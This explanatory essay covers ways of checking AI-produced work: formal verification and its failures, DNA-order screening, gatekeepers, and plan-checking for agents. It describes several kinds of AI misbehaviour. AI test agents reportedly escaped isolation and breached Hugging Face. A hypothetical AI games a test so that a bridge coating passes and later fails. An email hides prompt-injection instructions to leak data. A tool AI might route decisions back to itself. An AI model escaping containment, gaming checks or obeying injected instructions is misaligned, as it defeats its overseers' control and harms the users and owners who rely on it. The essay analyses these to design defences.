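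### The enzyme dispute

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system that scientists adapted to edit genes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a series of short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, next to one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. Human scientists then did the laboratory work.

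Anyone with access to the DNA data can check that the repeats exist, but showing that the system could edit genes is much harder. Anthropic's early experiments suggest that it might be programmable, as CRISPR is. The company does not know what the system does, and other scientists have not yet reviewed the results. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called them interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing (Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

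No experiment can show that a discovery is new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who recently completed his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had already found essentially the same thing. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* reports that the team identified the sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons" but had not published them. Mestre had used Claude extensively and says it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and emails with collaborators. He denies that the system resembles CRISPR.

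Mestre says he cannot prove that Anthropic used his work. He thinks it more likely that the company's scientists already knew more, and guided the search more closely, than the announcement implied. Scripps News reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a Stanford team has independently described a comparable but distinct system.

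If Mestre's account is right, the system is real but not new, and an AI may not have discovered it on its own. A pattern is more credible when two groups find it independently, but this would not apply if Claude had learned of it from Mestre's files. Records of what the model was trained on and what the agents read could help settle this. Outsiders would need access to those records, since no one can tell from the DNA who found the pattern first.

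### Checks before an experiment

An experiment can do harm before it gives a result, so researchers usually start with the tests that can do the least damage, moving from computer models to cells, then to animals and small groups of volunteers. They can stop a dangerous product at any stage, but the tests done before human trials can miss a harm that occurs only in people.

Many companies that make DNA to order screen each request. A program compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and staff check who the customer is and why they want it. Suppose 100 of a million orders are dangerous, and the program flags 99 percent of dangerous orders and 1 percent of harmless ones. It catches 99 dangerous orders and misses one, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless orders, so staff have to clear about a hundred of those for every dangerous order they stop. If a company set the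 program to flag fewer orders to save work, more dangerous ones would get through, and a single one could do far more harm than thousands of false alarms.

AI-designed sequences are harder to screen because they may not closely resemble anything on the list. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues reported that AI could redesign proteins of concern so that some screening programs missed them. After updates, the programs caught about 97 percent, on average, of the versions judged most likely to work. The study took place entirely on computers, so it did not show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

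Developers can also limit what an AI is able to propose. The developers of the models used to design the bacteriophage genomes excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the training data. Anthropic blocks protein design in the public version of its Claude Fable 5 model. The company also says its laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect humans.

If the AI runs the laboratory itself, as in A-Lab, a monitor like the one for the water pump can block any instruction outside a list of permitted ingredients, quantities and temperatures. The monitor would not catch an unforeseen harmful reaction between permitted ingredients.

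### Whether tested products belong with proven ones

Some would reserve the term "checkable artifact" for products with a proof or a certificate. A bad product can pass an experiment by luck, and how often a pass is misleading depends on the producer, even though the customer was supposed to be able to ignore who that was. The problem is worse if the producer wants to cheat. Suppose an AI designs a bridge coating that survives a 1,000-hour laboratory test but cracks in its tenth winter. If the AI chose the coating because it would pass the test and fail later, the test's ordinary false-positive rate doesn't measure the danger. A proof would at least cover every winter that the world model allows.

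The case for including tested products is that the AI still finishes its work and hands over something other people can examine, and they can repeat the test without trusting what the AI says about the product. Proofs about physical systems also depend on experiments. The proof for the water tank's controller uses the pump's gain, which engineers had to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a limit on the probability of failure as a guarantee, although an experiment supports such a limit only for conditions like those tested.

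Including tested products is reasonable if each comes with a record of the test, the number of attempts and the conditions covered. The customer can also make cheating harder by choosing the conditions after the AI has delivered the design. Suppose engineers test the coating for a year at 300 randomly chosen sites. A coating that would fail at 1 percent of all sites in its first year has only about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing at all 300, whatever the AI intended. But a one-year test can't show how the coating will hold up in its tenth year, however many sites it covers, so the owner would still have to keep inspecting the bridge.

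## Installing verified parts in large unverified systems

Like the coating on a bridge, a verified program usually becomes part of something larger that nobody has verified. The cold store's controller runs on an operating system, reads the thermometer through another company's code and may take instructions over a network. The proof about the controller applies only while these neighbors behave as the proof assumes. An engineer can install such a part in five steps:

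1. Choose the part whose failure would do the most damage.
2. Isolate it, so that other programs cannot change its memory or take over its devices.
3. Write down what it assumes about its neighbors and what it guarantees in return.
4. Check those assumptions wherever data or commands enter the verified part.
5. Test the assembled system.

### A parser behind careless code

Suppose the owner wants to change the temperature settings from a phone. A receiving program collects each message from the network and passes it to a parser, which turns it into a command for the controller. Attackers can send messages too, so the parser is a good part to verify. A proof shows that the parser either returns a permitted command or rejects the message, and that it never writes outside its own memory. The proof assumes every message is under 1,024 bytes.

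The unverified receiving program passes messages of up to 1,500 bytes to the parser. When a 1,400-byte message arrives, the parser may write past the space reserved for messages and overwrite the temperature settings. The proof is correct, but it does not cover messages of that length.

The owner could prove that the receiving program never passes on more than 1,023 bytes, but every new version of that program would need a new proof. A short check placed between the two programs to discard longer messages would be easier to maintain. Better still, the engineer can move the check into the parser and prove the guarantee for messages of any length, which removes the assumption.

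The check works only if the parser is isolated. If the receiving program can still write to a message after the parser measures it, a fault in that program could replace a short message with a long one. The parser should copy the message into memory that only it can change, then check the copy. It should also measure the message instead of relying on the length stated inside it. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, leaked secret keys because the library used a stated length without checking it.

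Finally, the engineer tests the whole system with messages of 0, 1,023, 1,024 and 1,500 bytes, and with messages that arrive twice, in pieces or out of order.

### A drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran in three 18-month phases (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). One team worked on a small open-source quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that has room for two pilots but can fly without them.

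At the start, a "red team" of professional penetration testers had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The testers could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including its flight control and communications, in a language designed to rule out memory errors. They proved that the new software discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials, and that any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually gets to the motor controller. Jamming can still stop messages from arriving. The new version implemented only about 80 percent of the original's GPS waypoint navigation. The red team, again with access to the source code,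 spent another six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed.

Few manufacturers can replace that much software, so the second phase kept some unverified code. The quadcopter's mission computer ran the verified communications code in one partition and Linux with a camera program in another. The verified seL4 kernel kept the partitions apart. Boeing set up the helicopter similarly. This time the red team also received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if it had already broken in. It destroyed the camera program during a quadcopter flight, but it could not escape the partition or affect either vehicle's flight. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

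The third phase added a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other commands when a vehicle is about to leave its permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave its zone.

Linux and the camera software remained unverified, and the program assumed that the hardware was correct. The red team did not test physical attacks, and six weeks without a break-in does not prove that one is impossible. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards were also describing their own work, since they managed the program, according to *SMACCM*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Still, the contrast with the first test is good evidence, because the testers had the source code and the same amount of time in both tests, plus administrator rights in the second phase.

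### How seL4 keeps the partitions apart

A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the processor. The seL4 microkernel gives each partition its own memory and lets programs communicate only through channels the system's designer has authorized. A program in the Linux partition can damage everything there, but it cannot write to the flight software's memory. The flight software's proof therefore does not need to cover what Linux does, apart from the messages it sends.

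Proving this isolation took a lot of work. According to Fisher and colleagues, designing and writing the kernel's 10,000 lines of C took two person-years, and proving them correct took 11 more. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. The team spent another nine person-years improving its tools. The kernel is slightly slower than an unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles instead of 206 for a standard message between programs.

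In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe later proofs that cover access control and the kernel's compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. But the seL4 white paper calls the kernel "bug free" only with respect to its specification. The kernel also enforces whatever channels the designer authorizes, so if the designer lets Linux write to the flight software's memory, seL4 will permit it.

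The 11 person-years are easier to justify for a kernel than for a single application, because every system that runs on the kernel can use the same proof. Fisher and colleagues recommend first verifying parts that many systems share, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

### Where verified systems have failed

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers so that the service survives if one fails. Two of the bugs were in specifications, three were in verification tools, and 11 were in what the paper calls the shim layer, the code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer.

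One of Verdi's bugs was much like the parser's. When a server came back online after missing about 200 requests, it asked the others for all of them. The others sent these in a single packet too big for the space reserved for it, and the returning server crashed. The developers enlarged the space, but a server that had missed about 2,500 requests then needed a packet larger than the network protocol allows, and the sender stopped responding to its clients. After they improved the error handling, a server that had missed more than 500,000 requests could still crash the sender, because the proof set no limit on memory use and a function generated from verified code ran out of memory.

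The other shim bugs came from similar assumptions. Chapar's developers had assumed that the network never loses or duplicates packets, and Verdi's had assumed that the computer never crashes halfway through writing to disk.

The bugs in specifications and tools did not make the servers misbehave, but they weakened the guarantee. By changing seven lines of IronFleet, the researchers removed its protection against carrying out a request twice, and the verifier still accepted the changed code. IronFleet's build tool also reported success for any program if the underlying prover crashed, for example because it ran out of memory.

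Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the search and found no errors in the parts with proofs, which were the protocols that keep the copies consistent. A year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol errors. This comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Three prototypes are also too few to show how common each type of bug is in general.

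The researchers used what they had learned to build tests that automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The tests scramble network traffic, interrupt disk writes, disable parts of the program to check whether the verifier reports an error, and give the verifier false claims that it should reject. The owner of the cold store could run all of these tests before installing a controller.

CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, was among the compilers tested with Csmith. This tool writes random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and checks whether the compiled programs give different results. By 2011 it had exposed 325 compiler bugs. Eleven were in CompCert, according to Fonseca and colleagues. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code, and in its model of the hardware. Csmith's developers used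 about six years of processor time looking for bugs in the verified middle of CompCert and found none, but they found bugs in the middle of every other compiler they tested. CompCert's developers have since verified the front end too.

Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs, drew the most criticism in 2026. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in them. Nine were in unverified code, including a fault that caused real decryption failures in part of Signal's protocol. In another, a message counter could return to zero and reuse a number that must never repeat. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026) explains that this reuse can let attackers forge or read messages.

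The other four were in specifications and proofs, and included the three errors that Symbolic Software had reported in libcrux. One specification was meant to divide by a power of two, 2ᵈ, and round to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor before dividing, but the specification always added 1,664, the right number for a neighboring function. When *d* is 1, it therefore turned an input of 0 into 832 instead of 0. The program was correct, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build settings made the verifier accept that part without checking it. For the same reason, nobody noticed a false statement that every number from 0 to 4,095 fits in a single bit.

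In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, says that the company documents which parts have proofs and that every code change has to pass verification again. Symbolic Software found no automated build that switched on the skipped checks. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, so his paper is not independent confirmation, but anyone can inspect the public build files.

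Bhargavan also describes an older library, HACL*, which Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which has 1,800 lines, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source.

In a second paper, *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) attacked the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into the language of its proofs. He wrote five flawed programs that passed their tests and went through the translator without a warning. He built the flaws on purpose, so they don't show that real programs contain such flaws, but a producer that wanted to cheat could do the same.

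AI-written programs have failed in similar places. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the faults in the file-compression program lean-zip were in an unverified archive reader and in Lean's runtime. The result was better in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026), where AI wrote a verified interpreter for 47 instructions and placed it inside an unverified layer of C++. The assembled program passed 265 tests and ran on 98 million automatically generated inputs without crashing or hanging. But AI also wrote the 265 tests, and a program can return wrong answers without crashing.

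These are the bugs by location, with the shim layer, the unverified front end and other unverified code counted as part of the boundary:

| System | Specification | Boundary | Tools | Hardware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 2 | 11 | 3 | Not examined |
| CompCert (11 bugs) | None reported | Some | None reported | Some |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 3 | 9 | 1 false statement that the build never checked | None reported |
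| lean-zip | None reported | 1 | 1, in the runtime | None reported |

The counts partly depend on where people looked. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications and left out bugs in the operating system and hardware.

### Faults in the hardware

CompCert's developers could correct the error in their model of the processor, but a chip can also fail to behave as its manufacturer describes. Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in closely packed rows. In 2014, researchers showed that a program can disturb the charges in neighboring rows and flip their bits by repeatedly reading the same rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Google researchers used the effect to gain full control of a computer from an ordinary program.

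Rowhammer undermines the assumption that a program can change only the memory it is allowed to write to. In principle, malware in a drone's Linux partition could flip a bit in the flight software without breaking seL4's rules.

Timing can also break isolation. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploit how processors guess which instructions come next and start running them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong guess, but the discarded work changes how long later memory accesses take, and another program can use those times to work out secret data.

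Engineers can reduce these risks, but they cannot rule them out by verifying software alone. Common error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit in each group of 64 and detects two, but it may miss three or more. Engineers can also leave unused rows of memory between partitions or run the flight software on a separate computer.

### When proofs stop working

Upgrading the prover can break a proof, just as changing the code can. Automated provers search for proofs by rules of thumb, and a new version may no longer find one that an older version found. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026) describes a case from Ochem, the product chief of AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a programming language designed for formal proof. Seven years earlier, he had proved that some code for copying data in memory was correct. The code had not changed, but the latest prover could no longer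 complete the proof. He expected the repair to take several days and kept putting it off.

He gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code and an old blog post about it. After a few hints on strategy, the agent repaired the proof in about an hour. It then made the proof easier to check, reducing the time limit the prover needed per attempt from 600 seconds to 120. The agent spent most of the time running the prover.

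This is a single success reported by a company that sells the tools, and the conditions were favorable. The code was already correct, and it contained notes for the prover explaining why. A better test would take a few hundred past updates from several projects and record how often an agent repairs the proof, at what cost, and whether it leaves the specification unchanged. Some repairs are predictable enough to automate without AI. In 2021, Ringer, Porter and colleagues showed how to convert proofs automatically when programmers replace one way of storing data with an equivalent one.

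As with a new proof, the agent should not be able to change the specification or the assumptions.

A change is more dangerous when the proof still passes. Suppose the parser's engineer assumed that the receiving program discards long messages, as an older version did, but a new version accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes. The parser's code hasn't changed, so its proof still passes every night even though the assumption is now false. Repair tools would not detect the problem, but a length check in the running system would catch the first long message.

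### How much is worth verifying

Cheap proof repair matters most for code that changes often. Suppose a proof costs $50,000 and lasts ten years, which averages $5,000 a year. If the code changes 20 times a year and each repair takes an engineer three days at $1,000 a day, repairs add $60,000 a year. If an agent and a short review cost $500 per repair, that falls to $10,000. For code that changes once a year, the saving is only $2,500.

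The cost of a new proof also limits the cost of repairing an old one, because the owner can always start again. Sun and colleagues spent $467 to verify the cryptographic library that Signal uses, given its specifications, without changing the code. In 2017, Fisher and colleagues had advised against verifying existing programs because it was much harder than writing the code and the proof together. The proof of Signal's library covers only the portable version, not the faster ones that use special processor instructions, so an owner who installs the library has to make sure that the computer runs the verified version.

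Even a proof that takes little effort may prevent few failures if the code has already been thoroughly tested. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large verification effort found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, though it did find missing safety warnings, documentation errors and some wrong results from arithmetic operations. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verification exposed a routine that could return wrong bytes when a program asked for its output in several pieces. Engineers independently found the same bug by comparing the routine's results with those of another version.

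In 2017, Fisher and colleagues thought people would probably never fully verify all software and didn't need to. Easier proofs and repairs make it reasonable to verify more of it, but someone still has to identify each part's assumptions about its neighbors. The code at the boundary between verified and unverified parts is often the best code to verify next. IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied, and they found no bugs in its shim layer. In the cold store, the owner could verify the receiving program after the parser, and then the code that reads the thermometer. No proof can rule out a broken thermometer, so the owner would still need a second one and an alarm that sounds when their readings differ.

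## Choosing between a checked artifact and an AI that acts

The owner of the cold store might wonder whether letting an AI run it directly would be simpler than all this work on parsers and thermometers. The choice depends on how much the check is worth to the owner and how much work it takes.

A delivered controller does nothing until someone installs it. The owner can spend a week checking the proof, get a second opinion or reject the product, and no food is at risk in the meantime. If the checker is sound, its verdict is equally reliable whatever the AI's motives were. An insurer can repeat the check, and the owner of a similar warehouse can reuse the controller after confirming that the world model fits their building.

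In exchange, the owner has to wait for the controller and pay someone to write the specification and measure how fast the air warms. The controller also follows the same rule until someone orders a new controller, whereas an AI operating the valve directly might notice that the staff prop the loading door open at eight every morning, and cool the air beforehand. An AI that may only deliver checkable products will do some jobs badly or not at all, such as calming a customer whose delivery is late.

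Suppose using the controller instead of an AI at the valve costs an extra $30,000 a year, with $20,000 going to electricity and $10,000 to the specification and checks. If one bad command could spoil $500,000 of food, the controller is worth its cost on average only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a loss by at least 6 percentage points. For a store with $30 million of vaccines, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is enough. Nobody can measure such a small chance by testing the AI for a few months, so the case for the controller is much stronger in the vaccine store.

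### The dispute over tools and agents

Owners also have competitors, and people have long disputed whether cautious uses of AI can survive competition. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) criticized an AI safety nonprofit for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. Tools and agents both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then describes the action to the user, while an agent carries it out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Karnofsky thought that developers could almost always build the tool version, and that it would be extremely useful and far safer.

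Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the nonprofit, replied in the comments that the mathematics of a tool is not much easier to get right than that of an agent. Another commenter worried that people would follow big, complicated plans without understanding them. Unlike the advice from Karnofsky's tools, a checkable artifact partly addresses this worry, because the customer has to understand only the specification.

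*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern, 2016) argues that agents will outcompete tool AIs, partly for economic reasons. If people take up a fraction *h* of the time a job needs, speeding up everything else can make the job at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for human approval can never run more than twice as fast, and a rival without that step will beat it. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess contests between teams of people and computers, the grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square.

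His other reason is that acting helps an AI learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to try next. Similarly, a medical trial that adapts to early results can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. But this argument is only about performance, and an agent that performs better may also do more that its owner never wanted.

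Karnofsky addresses the competitive pressure in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay. He argues that someone who releases an unsafe agent to get ahead of rivals would also ignore any theory of safe agents, and concludes that the remedy is security measures to stop such people.

### What coding agents show

Developers have built agents, as Gwern predicted. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to business sense and user demand. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 independently rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks.

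An AI also does better work when it can act. A coding agent can run its program, read the error messages and try again, and the successful proof-writing systems of 2025 and 2026 worked the same way. But a coding agent usually delivers a change to a program, which someone can test or reject before anyone uses it. Gwern's argument therefore holds up well as a case for letting AI act while it works, but less well as a claim that people have to give up the final check.

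Checking slows the work down. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours to write a new feature and a colleague needs 10 hours to review it. If an AI writes it in one hour, the job takes 11 hours with the review and one hour without, which makes skipping the review very tempting. A machine check that takes six minutes almost removes the delay. Someone might first need five hours to write the specification for that check, but later versions of the feature can reuse it.

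Ammann believes that the ability to verify software has not kept pace with AI's ability to write it. She expects this to lead to security incidents that nobody prevents and useful applications that nobody trusts enough to adopt. This is her judgment, and her program exists to close the gap. She does not measure how much AI-written code goes unchecked. Gwern expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. The people who read the specifications may well become careless, even though a proof checker applies the same rules to every proof.

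Checkers also weaken Gwern's argument about learning, because an AI can get feedback from them without acting on the outside world. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple expects AI companies to train models on this kind of feedback, which he considers much harder to cheat than ordinary tests. But an AI can't learn facts about the outside world from a proof checker, such as what time the loading door opens.

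### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's program, which began in 2024, aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", which lets the AI's output take effect only after a check.

In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to the web page for Ammann's program, AI had advanced faster than projected, which disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If anyone can get such an AI without a gatekeeper, showing that gatekeepers work does little to restrain people who don't want one.

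ARIA had already dropped a plan to spend £18 million on training specialized AI models, and moved the money to its verification tools. Dalrymple, who ran the program at the time, said in November 2025 that he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the skills needed anyway. ARIA then canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, but let existing ones finish. It is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

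The new plan depends less on countries agreeing to restrict AI. A gatekeeper protects people only from an AI whose output passes through it, whereas verified software can resist attacks from anyone's AI. Dalrymple's leading example was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. One country could install it even if no other countries restricted their AI agents.

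ARIA's decision is some evidence for Gwern's view that competition favors agents, since ARIA wanted gatekeepers and no longer counts on them, but it is not evidence that a gatekeeper would fail technically.

### Actions before and after the hand-over

Verification does not remove the need for trustworthy AI either. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One reason is that an AI also takes actions while writing a proof or a program. It may run commands, download software and search the internet for hours or days, and the final check examines only the product.

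In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

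The test was designed to measure hacking skills, with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often an AI would do this while writing a proof. But it shows that a developer cannot assume that its isolation works. Proof-writing is easier to contain than most work, because the specification, the libraries and the checker all fit on a computer with no network connection. Karnofsky's approach to data suits this arrangement, because the AI works with the data it has been given and, if it needs more, explains what it needs and why. People review these requests, and can drop some of the reviews once experience shows that they are unnecessary. Isolation still leaves one way out, because an accepted product can carry information.

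The AI makes its decisions before the hand-over, but they still have effects afterwards. The cold store's controller responds to every reading according to a rule the AI chose before the owner checked it, and those responses affect the food. Gwern points out that even Google Maps, which only suggests routes, changes the traffic.

The product may also turn the AI back into an agent. *Tools want to become agents*, an online essay, argues that the best plan a tool AI can propose may be to use that AI as an agent. If the owner asks for the cheapest way to run the store, the AI could deliver a program that contacts the AI over the internet for every decision. The specification should therefore require the program to work without the AI.

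### Plans that a program checks first

Tasks that consist of actions on a computer allow an intermediate option. *Guardians of the Agents* (Meijer, 2025) proposes that the AI write its intended actions as a short program, which a checker examines before any action happens.

Suppose a woman asks her AI agent to summarize her email, and one message contains hidden instructions to send the summary to an outside address. An ordinary agent may obey them. In Meijer's design, the AI must first write a plan to fetch the messages, summarize them, and show her the summary. It sees the mail only after the plan is written, so the hidden instructions can't add a step.

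An attacker could also hide instructions in the description of the mail tool, which the AI reads before it writes the plan. The checker deals with this by tracing where data can go. If company policy forbids sending the contents of fetched mail outside the company, the checker rejects any plan that could send them there. Meijer prefers checking the plan to asking the user to approve every action, because people soon click "Allow" without reading. He also prefers it to a monitor that stops a bad action midway, when some of the damage may already be done.

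The checker enforces only the rules in its specification. In another of Meijer's examples, a user wants to delete two files, foo.txt and bar.txt, and the AI plans to delete every file whose name ends in ".txt". If the specification requires only that those two files be gone, the plan passes and also deletes the user's other text files. To prevent this, the specification must also require that every other file remain.

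The plan can also go wrong if a tool doesn't behave as described. The checker relies on those descriptions, so a faulty mail tool could still leak messages. Some facts are unknown until the plan runs, and Meijer adds checks at that stage. A hostile message can still distort the summary because a language model has to read the message, and Meijer relies on conventional filters to guard against this.

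Plans are also awkward when the next step calls for judgment. If the woman wants the AI to accept any reasonable invitation, the plan has to let a language model decide which invitations are reasonable. The checker can at least ensure that, whatever the model answers, the plan only accepts or declines. Meijer expects planning in code to improve an agent's work, but says nobody has formally measured the effect.

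### A short decision guide

The choice depends mainly on how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, how quickly someone has to decide, and how good the available check is:

| Possible damage | Can someone undo it? | Time to decide | Best available check | What to ask of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes | Any | Spot checks afterwards | Act, with backups and a log (sorting photos) |
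| Moderate | Partly | Minutes | Rules that a program can apply to a plan | Write the plan as a program (handling email) |
| Large | No | Hours or longer | Proof, certificate or complete check | Deliver the product for checking (encryption software) |
| Large | No | Seconds or less | Proof based on a trusted model | Deliver a controller, with a monitor and a backup (water tank) |
| Large | No | Days or longer | Experiment or expert review | Make a proposal for people to test on a small scale (a new drug) |
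| Large | No | Seconds or less | None that deserves trust | Nothing; leave the AI out of the decision (firing a weapon) |

The possible damage also depends on how often the AI does the job. An agent that wrongly deletes one photo in a million does little harm on one person's phone. If a company runs it on 100 million accounts with 1,000 photos each, it deletes about 100,000 photos that people wanted to keep. Keeping every deleted photo for a few months so that people can recover it would be much easier than proving that the agent never makes this mistake.
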